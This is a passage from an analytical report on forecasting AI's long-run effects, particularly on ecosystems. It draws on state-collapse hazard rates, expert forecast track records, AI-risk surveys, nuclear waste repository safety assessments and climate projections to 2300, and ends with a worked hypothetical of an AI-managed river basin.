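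The rise in risk may be partly due to missing records. States that collapsed within a few years left fewer records, so the sample may omit many of them, which would make young states look safer than they were. The levelling off may also occur because fragile states collapse early, leaving survivors that are more stable on average, even if each state's own risk keeps rising with age.

Institutions can also outlast the state they belong to. Chinese dynasties fell, but their successors kept the writing system and much of the bureaucracy. A hazard rate for states would therefore be too high for a writing system or a system of exams. It may also be a poor guide to states run with AI, because AI might remove some of the usual causes of collapse, as the arguments about lock-in suggest.

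### Predicting the end from one revolution

The Industrial Revolution is probably the closest precedent for the changes some people expect from AI, but it happened only once. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) nevertheless infers from it that humanity has entered its final phase.

The argument uses a model that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in Earth's history. If *k* very unlikely steps must all happen within a limited time, the chance of completing them by time *t* is proportional to tᵏ. With six steps, the chance of finishing by the halfway point is 1/64 of the chance of finishing by the end, so any success will probably come late. Naudé counts at least six steps to the Industrial Revolution, including a large population, suitable institutions and cheap energy, and concludes that the Revolution came late in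 humanity's lifespan.

This doesn't follow. In Carter's model, the deadline is when the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. Nothing comparable sets a deadline for humanity, so the argument depends on assuming that there is one not far off. The number of steps is also a matter of choice, since another historian could merge "institutions" with "culture" or split either in two.

The data don't support six steps either. Naudé fitted the formula to estimates of world output between the years 1 and 1700 and got a *k* of 0.6. The paper then recalculates historical output to fit a *k* of 6, so the new figures can't be evidence for the assumption of six steps. In any case, Carter's formula gives the probability of an event, and the growth of one economy can't show how many steps led to it.

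Naudé gives several estimates of how long humanity or industrial civilisation might last. If people alive today are a random sample of everyone who will ever live, there are even odds that humanity will end within about 900 years. If the present is a random moment in the life of industrial civilisation, that civilisation will last between 8 and 13,000 more years, with 95% confidence. In a third estimate, waste heat would boil the oceans about 26 years after superintelligent AI arrives. The calculation assumes energy use grows by 31.5% a year but mistakenly divides by 35%, and the corrected figure is 30 years.

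The random-moment method puts the chance that something *a* years old will last another *t* years at a/(a + t). Industrial civilisation, at 326 years old, would have a 52% chance of lasting another 300 years. The formula uses only age, so a tax or a club that old would have the same chance. It implies that the yearly risk of ending falls as things get older, whereas Scheffer and colleagues found that states' yearly risk rose during their first two centuries. Where evidence about similar cases exists, it is a much better guide than age alone.

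### The effects that vanished

Historians have much more reason to study a forced-labour system that still seems to affect children's height than one that left no trace, and journals are less likely to publish a study that finds no lasting effect. Published cases are therefore selected partly because their effects lasted (*selection bias*), so they can't show how often effects last.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 historical events, of which 50 still have an effect. If their tests detect 80% of real effects, they will find 40. If the tests give a false alarm for 5% of the events that no longer have an effect, the researchers will also report about 48 effects that don't exist, and fewer than half of the reported effects will be real. Conley and Kelly found that the typical study in their sample had a false-alarm rate of 27%. At that rate, the researchers would report about 256 effects that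 don't exist, and about one in seven reported effects would be real.

The true share is probably higher, because researchers pick events whose effects seem likely to have lasted. But even if all 40 published findings were correct, a reader who saw only those might conclude that old events usually have lasting effects, when 95% of them had none.

A better method is to list the cases before checking how they turned out. A researcher could take every machine patented in one year of the eighteenth century and look for the effects of each. The study of states comes closer to this than the persistence studies do, because it includes many states that ended early.

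### Why people reversed some ecological harms

People have stopped the worldwide damage done by some technologies, but the damage done by others continues or can't be undone. The table compares four well-known examples.

| Source of harm | How visible was it? | Was there a substitute? | Who had to change? | Does it multiply by itself? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 | Yes | Mainly a few chemical companies | No | A 1987 treaty led to a phase-out, and the ozone layer is recovering |
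| Leaded petrol | Hard to see without blood tests | Yes | Mainly refiners and carmakers | No | The last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021 |
| Cane toads in Australia | Easy to see, but only after release | Yes, other pest control | Nobody can recall the toads | Yes | They are still spreading |
| Land clearance | Obvious | Partly, through higher yields | Millions of farmers and landowners | No | Trees can return, but some plants may not |

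Harmful practices are easier to end when people can see the damage, but visibility alone doesn't determine whether they end. People have gone on felling forests for thousands of years, though anyone can see the loss. Leaded petrol eventually disappeared despite lead in the blood being invisible, but this took almost a century from the 1920s, when doctors were already warning about it. Catalytic converters helped because lead ruins them, so once carmakers fitted them to meet pollution rules, they needed unleaded petrol too.

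The availability of substitutes and the number of producers seem to matter more. A fridge still works with a different coolant, and a treaty that binds a few large manufacturers is fairly easy to enforce. By contrast, a farmer who leaves a forest standing may lose a harvest, and there are millions of farmers to persuade.

Stopping the cause of a harm is enough only if the harm then fades. Ozone-destroying chemicals break down over decades, so the Antarctic ozone layer should recover around the 2060s. Lead from exhaust pipes, by contrast, stays in roadside soil. Australian scientists released cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar cane, and the toads then spread on their own. People can sometimes remove an invasive species from a confined place, as they did with the rats on South Georgia, but nobody knows how to remove the toads from Australia.

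Four examples can't establish a general rule, and these four are famous partly because they turned out so well or so badly. They are more useful for suggesting what to ask about a new technology.

### How far AI resembles these cases

The electricity use of data centres has most in common with the ozone case. Researchers can estimate it, clean power can replace coal and gas, and a few companies design most of the chips, so a treaty on data centres would have obvious places to start. AI itself resembles the ozone case less, because it has no harmless substitute. Drivers could switch from leaded to unleaded petrol and keep driving, but a country that gave up AI would lose the services it provides.

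AI that helps companies clear land or open mines would add to a kind of damage that people have rarely reversed. A chip treaty might slow this down, but thousands of separate firms and farms would still make the decisions. The *mita* is also a reason to look at what AI projects leave behind. A road built through a forest to serve a data centre could keep bringing in loggers long after the data centre closed.

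The loss of skills or political influence would be harder to stop than any of the four ecological harms, because people don't agree on how to measure it and each step towards it may benefit the person who takes it. For example, a clerk who lets AI decide a claim saves an hour that day, but any harm to the institution may not appear for years.

Once a developer has published an AI model's files, nobody can recall every copy, just as nobody can recall every cane toad. For now, though, people make most of the copies, and each copy needs chips and electricity to run, while a toad needs only insects and water. People can still switch off the hardware until machines can build their own chips and power stations, as they do in the industrial explosion scenario. The comparison with toads would then be much closer.

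## Expert surveys and the record of long-range forecasts

Researchers can't learn directly from history what a new technology will do, so they also ask experts for probabilities. How much weight these estimates deserve depends partly on how well people have predicted distant events before. That record is thin because few forecasters have made checkable predictions more than ten years ahead.

### Political forecasts after 25 years

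One of the few proper tests of long-range forecasts began in 1988 and 1997, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people to forecast slow changes in world politics. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would move or regions break away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last of them fell due in 2022.

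They mainly used the Brier score, which is

(f − x)²

where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The last column of the table gives the score for assigning every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that did change.

| Topic and horizon | Cases that changed | Forecasters' average score | Score from the true average rate |
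|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasters' errors more than doubled between 5 and 25 years on both topics, partly because more cases had changed by then. The last column allows for this by comparing their errors with those from predicting the true average rate. On borders, forecasters' errors were about a third smaller at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25. This is a demanding comparison, since nobody in 1997 could have known the true average rate.

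Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than non-specialists did. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to the others, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. But specialists in border disputes did no better than non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions may be enough to predict proliferation, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it feels seriously threatened.

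This is encouraging but weak evidence. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the result depends heavily on the forecasts for those three. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics that gave forecasters a fair chance, and 25 years is a twelfth of three centuries.

### Why older forecasts are hard to score

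Luke Muehlhauser looked for a longer record of forecasts in a 2019 review for Coefficient Giving and concluded that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to score, and few came with probabilities. Even when a forecast was clearly worded, the data needed to check it could be hard to find.

One of the review's examples is a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. This is hard to check because the wording leaves unclear whether a single link has to reach that speed or several links can reach it together. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to check, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was good, but it shows very little skill beyond simple extrapolation. World population was growing by about 1.8% a year in 1975, and extending that rate for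 25 years gives 6.4 billion.

### *The Limits to Growth* after fifty years

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is probably the best-known attempt to look a century ahead at society and the environment. It used a computer model, later called World3, to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution to 2100. In its standard scenario, growth continues until resources run short, and then industry and population collapse. The book presented its scenarios as possible patterns of behaviour rather than dated predictions, which makes them harder to judge right or wrong.

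*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios from a later version of the model with world data. In the two that fit best, growth stops within about a decade, but only one ends in collapse, caused by pollution. The scenario with the smallest decline fit worst, although the differences in fit were rarely large. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) then adjusted the model's settings to match the data more closely. The recalibrated model still shows overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, but most variables peak higher and a few years later.

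World3 has described half a century of growth reasonably well, but that record can't test its distinctive prediction, which is about the turning point from growth to decline. If one model of a pond predicts that duckweed will spread and level off, and another predicts that it will spread, smother the pond and die back, both will fit the first few weeks equally well. The recalibrated version of World3 still places the turning point in the future. Recalibration can't test the prediction either, because Nebel and colleagues chose the new settings to fit data they already had.

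The model is also a poor guide to ecological integrity because it tracks farmland and pollution but not wildlife. A marsh could lose all its birds without any change in the model's projections.

### Sceptical and worried forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, has asked people about AI's effects over an even longer period. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI, most of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about it. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read, debated and made forecasts.

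| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

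The gap between the two groups shrinks from more than a hundredfold in the top row to less than 1.5-fold in the next, partly because they disagreed about timing. Both expected very capable AI this century, but many sceptics thought it would take much longer to gain physical abilities, spread through the economy and become dangerous. The worried group placed most of its risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

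The questions also differ in which outcomes they count. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 99% of people wouldn't qualify if the survivors recovered. The thousand-year question also covered a halving of the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The two medians therefore can't show how much of the convergence comes from the longer period and how much from the broader list of harms.

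Three centuries falls between these horizons. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the whole period, about 9% would fall in the first 300 years. If more than half of the worried group's 40% fell before 2100, its figure for 300 years would be over 20%. By this rough calculation, the groups would still differ by a factor of two or more. The median sceptic expected people to still be the main force in 2326.

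Tetlock's 1997 forecasts of nuclear war also converged over the longer period. Proliferation experts put the chance within 10 years at 5% on average and other participants at 13%, but over 100 years their averages were 40% and 42%. Such convergence may reflect real agreement about what will happen eventually. It may also mean that everyone has little evidence and so gives a middling answer.

FRI's 2023 forecasts are now historical evidence, because participants made them soon after the release of GPT-4 and AI has changed greatly since. In 2025 the institute launched the much larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which several hundred experts regularly make forecasts. Most of the questions concern the years up to 2040, so these forecasts can be checked sooner, but they don't replace the thousand-year estimates.

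### A new date for superhuman AI researchers

Newer forecasts focus much more on when powerful AI will arrive than on what it will do afterwards. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

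Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

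In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made few changes to their previous forecast in August and felt somewhat more confident in it. A large revision within three months is a reasonable response to surprising data, but it also suggests the next revision could be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects several other forecasts that have moved earlier, but notes that many people remain sceptical of the new dates.

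Knowing exactly when AGI will arrive would help little in estimating its effects in 2326. Suppose AGI causes a change that then has a 0.1% chance of ending each year. The change has a 74% chance of lasting until 2326 if AGI arrives in 2027, and a 78% chance if it arrives fifty years later. Raising the annual chance of ending to 1% matters far more, because it cuts the chance from 74% to 5% if AGI arrives in 2027.

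When AGI arrives could still matter a great deal, because the timing could affect which change occurs. A country with fifty years to prepare might pass laws to protect its forests and keep people in charge of its institutions, while one with a single year probably wouldn't. Lifland and colleagues make a related argument for slowing down AI development, since they think companies aren't on track to make such systems safe. To estimate effects over centuries, though, an analyst would need to forecast how people will respond as well as when AGI will arrive.

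### What the probabilities can and can't show

Expert probabilities are most useful for showing where experts disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would change if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said it would be higher, eight said lower and four saw no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a warning. Agreeing on a forecast of fast growth therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement about risk.

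The size of a probability deserves less trust, partly because forecasters of distant events get almost no feedback. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 might have been 5% a year or close to zero. At 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of no nuclear war over that period, so the fact that none occurred doesn't rule out the higher figure.

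Answers also depend on how researchers ask. Tetlock's participants could answer only in multiples of 10%, so they had to record any probability below 5% as zero. About 65% of their answers were zero. A forecaster who saw a 4% chance of a border change in every five-year period would have answered zero for the first period, yet the chance of at least one change over three centuries would be 91%. This rounding could make a long-range estimate badly wrong even though it hardly affects a Brier score.

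Panels are rarely random samples. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, so their study can't show how common either view is. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the study, helped to find the worried group. So did members of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is widespread.

Participants may also influence one another. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

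n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a group of 11 is worth fewer than two independent people, and so is a group of 100. Averaging still helps when people make unrelated mistakes, and it improved Tetlock's 25-year forecasts most of all. But a larger panel can't remove an error that its members share.

The biggest problem with using surveys to estimate AI's effects on ecosystems is that they almost never ask about them. Every harm on FRI's thousand-year list is a harm to people, so AI could wipe out most other species without causing any of the listed harms. Hanson's Twitter poll about the biosphere is a rare exception.

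### Three questions about ecosystems

A better survey could follow *Forecasting Our World in Data*, which describes a Metaculus tournament about measurable trends over the next century. These three questions would apply the same approach to ecosystems:

1. **Wetlands.** Take 500 wetlands within 20 kilometres of large data centres that opened between 2026 and 2030, and match each with a similar wetland much farther away. What is the chance that those near data centres will have lost at least 5 percentage points more of their area by 2036, 2051, 2126 and 2326?
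2. **Reserves.** Take 1,000 nature reserves at random from the World Database on Protected Areas as it stood in 2026. How many will have lost legal protection for at least a tenth of their land by each of the same dates?
3. **Birds.** Take the bird species that the IUCN Red List, the main international register of threatened species, classed as critically endangered in 2026. What share will be extinct by 2051, 2126 and 2326 if world output grows by more than 15% in any year before 2050, and what share if it doesn't?

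The wetland question comes closest to measuring a counterfactual effect, because the distant wetlands show roughly what would have happened without a data centre nearby. The nearby and distant wetlands won't match perfectly, since companies may build where land is already under pressure.

The reserve question would give an early estimate of a hazard rate. At 0.1% a year, about 10 of the 1,000 reserves would have lost protection by 2036, compared with about 95 at 1% a year. Ten years of records would easily distinguish the two rates but would not show whether either would stay constant.

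Researchers could score only one version of the bird question, because output will either grow that fast or not. The difference between the two answers would still show whether experts expect explosive growth to help or harm birds. The rules would need to cover species that have probably died out but aren't yet listed as extinct on the Red List, since confirmation often takes decades.

Forecasters should be able to enter probabilities well below 1%, and the panel should include ecologists as well as AI specialists. Half the panel could estimate how many reserves will keep their protection and the other half how many will lose it, which would show how much the wording affects the estimates.

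Good scores in 2036 and 2051 wouldn't prove a forecaster right about 2326. But if ecologists did no better than generalists by 2051, there would be little reason to prefer their forecasts for the centuries after that. Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster on questions about borders, where specialists had no advantage even over five years.

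## Existing assessments that look centuries ahead

Hardly anyone has to defend a forecast about AI three centuries ahead, but engineers who bury nuclear waste have to defend estimates for much later dates. Some of the waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, so they have to satisfy a regulator that a repository will remain safe far into the future. Climate scientists and economists also publish projections to 2300 and beyond. These fields have all had to decide how to treat human behaviour, which is much harder to predict than the behaviour of rock or air.

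### Three repositories

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico holds waste from nuclear weapons production in a bed of salt 655 metres underground. Its safety assessment covers the 10,000 years after it closes. The US Environmental Protection Agency reviews the site every five years and in 2022 found that it still met the rules.

The EPA's safety rules for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, first covered 10,000 years. A court rejected this period in 2004 because scientific advisers had recommended protecting people at the time of greatest risk, however late that came. The rules now cover a million years, but the site holds no waste because the government never finished the project.

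Finland's Onkalo could become the first deep repository to take spent fuel from power stations. In August 2026 the Finnish regulator found no safety obstacle to an operating licence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). Later that month the operator, Posiva, drilled the first hole meant for a waste canister, according to Nuclear News's *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026). The government still had to grant the licence, and Posiva hoped to be ready by the end of the year. Enerdata's *Finnish nuclear regulator approves spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the licence would run until 2070, which covers only a tiny part of the time the waste must stay underground.

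### From a list of hazards to a legal limit

The basic method has five steps:

1. List every feature, event and process that could affect the repository.
2. Screen out those that don't matter.
3. Combine the rest into scenarios.
4. Model how much radioactivity would escape in each scenario.
5. Compare the result with a legal limit.

The Department of Energy's *Appendix SCR-2019 Feature, Event, and Process Screening for PA* (2019) sets out the first two steps for WIPP. Its list of features, events and processes has 245 entries, from earthquakes to microbes. The list began as a Swedish one that drew on nine earlier studies, which made the department less likely to overlook something.

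An entry can drop out because a regulation excludes it, it is too unlikely, or its effect would be too small. "Too unlikely" means less than one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which is about one in 100 million a year, or three in a million over three centuries. But for most of the entries it dropped as unlikely, the department could not estimate a meaningful probability and relied on a qualitative argument.

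The department can also leave out of its model features that would help contain the waste. The model assumes that the waste containers fail immediately, although the department's own calculations suggest that much of the steel will survive for 10,000 years. This makes the repository look worse than it probably is, which is sensible when the only question is whether releases stay below a limit.

The remaining entries go into scenarios in which people either leave the site alone or drill and mine there. Computer models then estimate the releases many times, using different values for the uncertain quantities. For WIPP, the chance of exceeding the limit on total releases over 10,000 years must be below one in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit must be below one in 1,000. For Yucca Mountain, the limit on the yearly dose to a highly exposed person is 0.15 millisieverts for the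 first 10,000 years and 1 millisievert after that. The world average dose from natural sources is about 2.4 millisieverts a year.

Even an assessment of a salt bed needs regular correction. Between 2014 and 2019 the department updated 84 entries and changed four of its screening decisions. For example, it had left out the gas that forms when radiation breaks down salty water, and then had to include it.

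The department had also removed mistakes in building and running the site from the original list, because its procedures were supposed to prevent them. In 2014 a badly packed drum burst underground and released radioactivity. In its 2025 approval letter, the EPA allowed two new waste areas, mainly to replace capacity lost through that accident and other operating problems. The accident shows that having procedures is a poor reason to take human error off a list, though it doesn't refute the 10,000-year calculation, which starts when the site closes.

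### One borehole instead of a forecast

In 1995 the National Academy of Sciences found no scientific basis for predicting human behaviour thousands of years ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*. Regulators therefore tell assessors what to assume about future human behaviour.

*Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for assessing the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. Assessors must let the geology, groundwater and climate change, but keep society, human biology, knowledge and technology as they are when the Department of Energy applies for a licence. They must also analyse a single intrusion, in which someone looking for water uses today's local methods to drill straight through a corroded waste package into the aquifer below,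 and doesn't seal the hole carefully. The exposed person is assumed to drink two litres of well water a day and eat like the present residents of Amargosa Valley, a nearby town.

This is a *standard intrusion scenario*. It is fixed without first estimating how likely intrusion is, much as a crash test drives a car into a wall at a set speed regardless of how often drivers hit walls. Using the same scenario for every applicant makes designs comparable and prevents anyone from passing by assuming that future people will be careful.

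The rules for WIPP also prescribe how often to assume people will intrude. Mining has a 1% chance of occurring in each century, or about 3% over three centuries and 63% over a hundred centuries. The future drilling rate is based on the current rate in the region. In 1996 the Department of Energy argued that markers and archives would make intrusion less likely for 600 years, but the EPA refused to count them. The model now effectively assumes that every public record of the site is lost 100 years after closure.

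The WIPP assessment leaves out future dams, irrigation, farms and towns because the rules limit the future human activities it considers to mining and drilling. It also leaves out human-caused climate change, although the Department of Energy accepts that greenhouse warming could affect how much water soaks into the ground there. An assessment with these exclusions can show that a repository meets its standard, but not that it would be safe in every likely future.

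### Four teams imagine the next 10,000 years

WIPP's scientists once asked experts to forecast the future of society. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how 16 experts in four teams toured the site, studied the problem for about two weeks each and then gave probabilities. One team consisted of an astrophysicist who also wrote science fiction, a decision analyst, a geographer and a physical scientist who had turned to social science.

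The teams broke their forecasts into steps. One team estimated a 1.8% chance that people would alter the weather above WIPP in the first 200 years. It multiplied five probabilities, all of them judgements: that technology would be advanced enough (100%), that the government would have lost effective control of the site (20%), that the climate would not have become wetter (90%), that someone would have invented weather control (20%) and that people would use it there (50%).

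| Team | Type of intrusion | Chance over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Drilling for oil and gas | 3.7% |
| Boston | Wells for injecting waste | 1.1%, 29% and 82% from three members |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Exploring for and extracting resources | 20% |
| Washington A | Machines, tunnelling and similar | 16% |
| Washington B | Drilling for oil and gas | 1.0% |

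The teams defined intrusion differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the three figures for injection wells come from members of one team, and the highest is about 75 times the lowest. Hora and colleagues had less confidence in those figures because the members submitted them later without giving reasons. Hora and colleagues also thought the teams' descriptions of possible futures were perhaps more valuable than the probabilities.

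One of those futures involved AI. In *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues imagined a "smart mole", an intelligent mining machine that tunnels sideways through rock at perhaps a metre a day and so would never see a warning on the surface. They suggested burying granite blocks or strong magnets in patterns that a machine could detect. They also noted that such machines might not treat radioactive waste as a danger, because it would not harm them. This point anticipates the argument from lost dependence by more than thirty years.

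The Washington A team assigned a 16% probability to intrusion by machines and tunnelling, most of it in the first three centuries after closure. The official calculation leaves this risk out because the rules treat drilling as the most severe intrusion that assessors need to consider. Regulators based the prescribed scenario on drilling rigs, so it is useful only for assessing dangers that resemble drilling.

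Benford and colleagues decided how far ahead to extrapolate by looking at how long political institutions have lasted. Some countries have lasted for 225 years, so they thought trends could be a guide over that period. Hardly any political institution has lasted 1,000 years, though the Catholic Church has. Three centuries is between these two periods and closer to the shorter one. They also visited a site a few miles from WIPP where the government had set off an underground nuclear explosion in 1961. Less than thirty years later, the site's only marker was weathered and had moved.

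### Climate and income in 2300

Climate modellers also take human activity as an input. They give a model a pathway of greenhouse gas emissions or concentrations and calculate how the air, ocean and ice respond. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives these ranges for 2300.

| Pathway | Warming since the late nineteenth century | Sea-level rise |
|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | 1.0 to 2.2 °C | 0.3 to 3.1 metres |
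| Very high emissions | 6.6 to 14.1 °C | 1.7 to 6.8 metres, or up to 16 if ice cliffs collapse |

The two ranges for warming don't overlap, so what people emit matters more than the uncertainty in the physics. But we can learn little from the pathways about how people will behave after 2100. In the very high one, for example, emissions from fossil fuels fall in a straight line to zero by 2250.

Lyon, Saupe and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Change Research and Action Must Look Beyond 2100*, ran a climate model to 2500 under three emissions pathways and estimated where crops could grow and where heat would endanger people. The effects became much worse after 2100 unless emissions fell quickly. The projections do not account for AI, although the paper includes an artist's picture of India in 2500 that shows robots farming land where people need protective clothing.

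Economists need projections this long because a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today does damage for centuries. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂*, used projections to 2300 from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Unlike the waste regulators, they tried to forecast how society would change and assigned probabilities to the results. They extended the United Nations' statistical method for population, combined a model of past economic growth with experts' forecasts, and asked experts how emissions would depend on growth. They then sampled from all of these to generate thousands of possible futures.

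In the middle projection, world population peaks at around 11 billion in the next century and falls to about 7 billion by 2300. But the projections for 2300 range from about 2 billion to more than 20 billion. Income is even harder to project because small differences in growth compound. If income per person grew by 0.5% a year, it would be about four times today's level in 2300. At 2% a year, it would be more than 200 times today's level.

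Rennert and colleagues estimate that each extra tonne of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage, with future harm discounted (90% range $44 to $413). This figure, the social cost of carbon, includes deaths from heat and cold, lost harvests, energy bills and coastal damage. It omits losses of wild species, so it could be the same whether most wetlands vanished or thrived.

These projections have no variable for AI. It can affect them only if an expert considers it when forecasting growth or emissions, and the growth model was fitted to data from a period in which no country automated most of its work. If output doubled every two years, as it might in an industrial explosion, it would grow about 1,000-fold in twenty years, far more than 2% annual growth would achieve by 2300. The climate calculation responds to greenhouse gases, so it would also miss the waste heat from such an explosion. The projections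 are a reasonable starting point for a world where AI changes growth modestly, but their ranges shouldn't be read as covering more extreme scenarios.

### A river basin run by AI

An analyst could try the method used for nuclear waste on a hypothetical case. Suppose an AI system takes over the dams, sluices and pumps of a river basin in 2026 and divides the water between farms, towns and a marsh. The analyst wants to assess the next 300 years.

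No law sets the limits, so the analyst has to choose them. Here the marsh must keep at least 80% of its present area, and no town may go without water for more than three days. The cut-off for unlikely events is one chance in 10,000, as at WIPP, but over 300 years instead of 10,000 years. The last two "prescribe" rows in the table correspond to WIPP's borehole.

| Feature, event or process | Decision | Reason |
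|---|---|---|
| Silt fills the reservoirs | Keep | At 0.5% of capacity a year, they are full after 200 years |
| Rainfall and snowmelt change | Keep | Climate models give a range |
| Salt builds up in irrigated soil | Keep | It is slow, measurable and hard to reverse |
| Pumps drain the aquifer | Keep | It may not refill within the period |
| A meteorite hits a dam | Drop | Too unlikely |
| The system's computers warm the river | Drop | Effect too small |
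| Better forecasts prevent floods | Keep | It is one of the main benefits |
| Farmers respond to a more reliable supply | Keep | It could use up the water saved |
| A faulty update opens every gate | Keep | One error could affect all the dams |
| Operators forget how to run the gates | Prescribe | The system fails in the driest month and stays off for 90 days |
| A future owner changes the system's goal | Prescribe | For 20 years it maximises farm income |

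The transfer works well for the first four rows because silt, salt and groundwater follow the same physical laws whoever governs the basin, and engineers already have models of them. It would work even better for something the basin has to contain, such as mercury in the mud behind an old dam, because that closely resembles a waste repository. The reservoir calculation is useful on its own because it shows that the dams would need dredging or replacing a century before the assessment period ends.

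The approach of prescribing scenarios also works for AI systems. Nobody can estimate the chance that an owner in 2190 will care only about farm income, but the analyst can work out whether the marsh would survive twenty years under such an owner. If it wouldn't, the designers could put the marsh's share of the water beyond the system's control, for instance by supplying it through a fixed channel with no gate.

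Waste assessors can ignore helpful effects because they only need to show that harms stay under a limit. Someone deciding whether to use AI at all has to compare harms with benefits, so leaving out benefits such as preventing floods would bias the decision against AI.

A more serious problem is that the AI system being assessed will change, whereas the salt at WIPP has been there for 250 million years. If the basin's operators replaced their system every five years, they would have replaced it sixty times by 2326. If each replacement had a 1% chance of losing the rule that protects the marsh, the rule would have a 55% chance of surviving all sixty. If the chance of loss were 0.1%, the rule's chance of survival would be 94%. Engineers can test salt under pressure in a laboratory today, but nobody can test the fortieth replacement before it exists. The rule for Yucca Mountain would avoid this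 difficulty by holding technology constant, but the analyst would then have to assume that a system due for replacement in 2031 stayed in use for three centuries.

The AI system also changes the basin, which can invalidate the earlier screening. Suppose the river carries 100 units of water a year, of which farms take 60 and the marsh gets 40. By reducing waste, the system cuts the farms' use to 48, leaving 52 for the marsh. The supply is now so reliable that farmers plant orchards and expand until they use 64, which leaves the marsh with 36, less than it had at the start. Farmers can skip a year of wheat in a drought, but orchards die without water. An analyst who had excluded droughts because the old farms coped with them would now have to include them again.

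The rules for WIPP require the assessment to be repeated every five years, which is a partial remedy. Reviewers of the basin could notice the orchards while the trees were still saplings and cap the farms' share of the water. If they waited another two or three reviews, farmers would have borrowed money against the trees, and the reviewers would have to choose between the orchards and the marsh.

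## How to build an estimate under deep uncertainty

Weighing AI's harms against its benefits requires at least rough probabilities. Under *deep uncertainty*, analysts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. They can still build an estimate, mainly to find out which unknowns matter most, and then look for a policy that works tolerably well however those unknowns turn out.

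### Multiplying the four parts

The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected effect = chance that the pathway starts × size of the effect × share that would not have happened anyway × effect-years

An effect-year is one year of the effect at full strength. If an effect has a constant hazard rate *h*, the expected number of effect-years over *T* years is

(1 − e^(−hT))/h

Over 300 years, this comes to about 50 effect-years at a hazard of 2% a year and about 226 at 0.2%.

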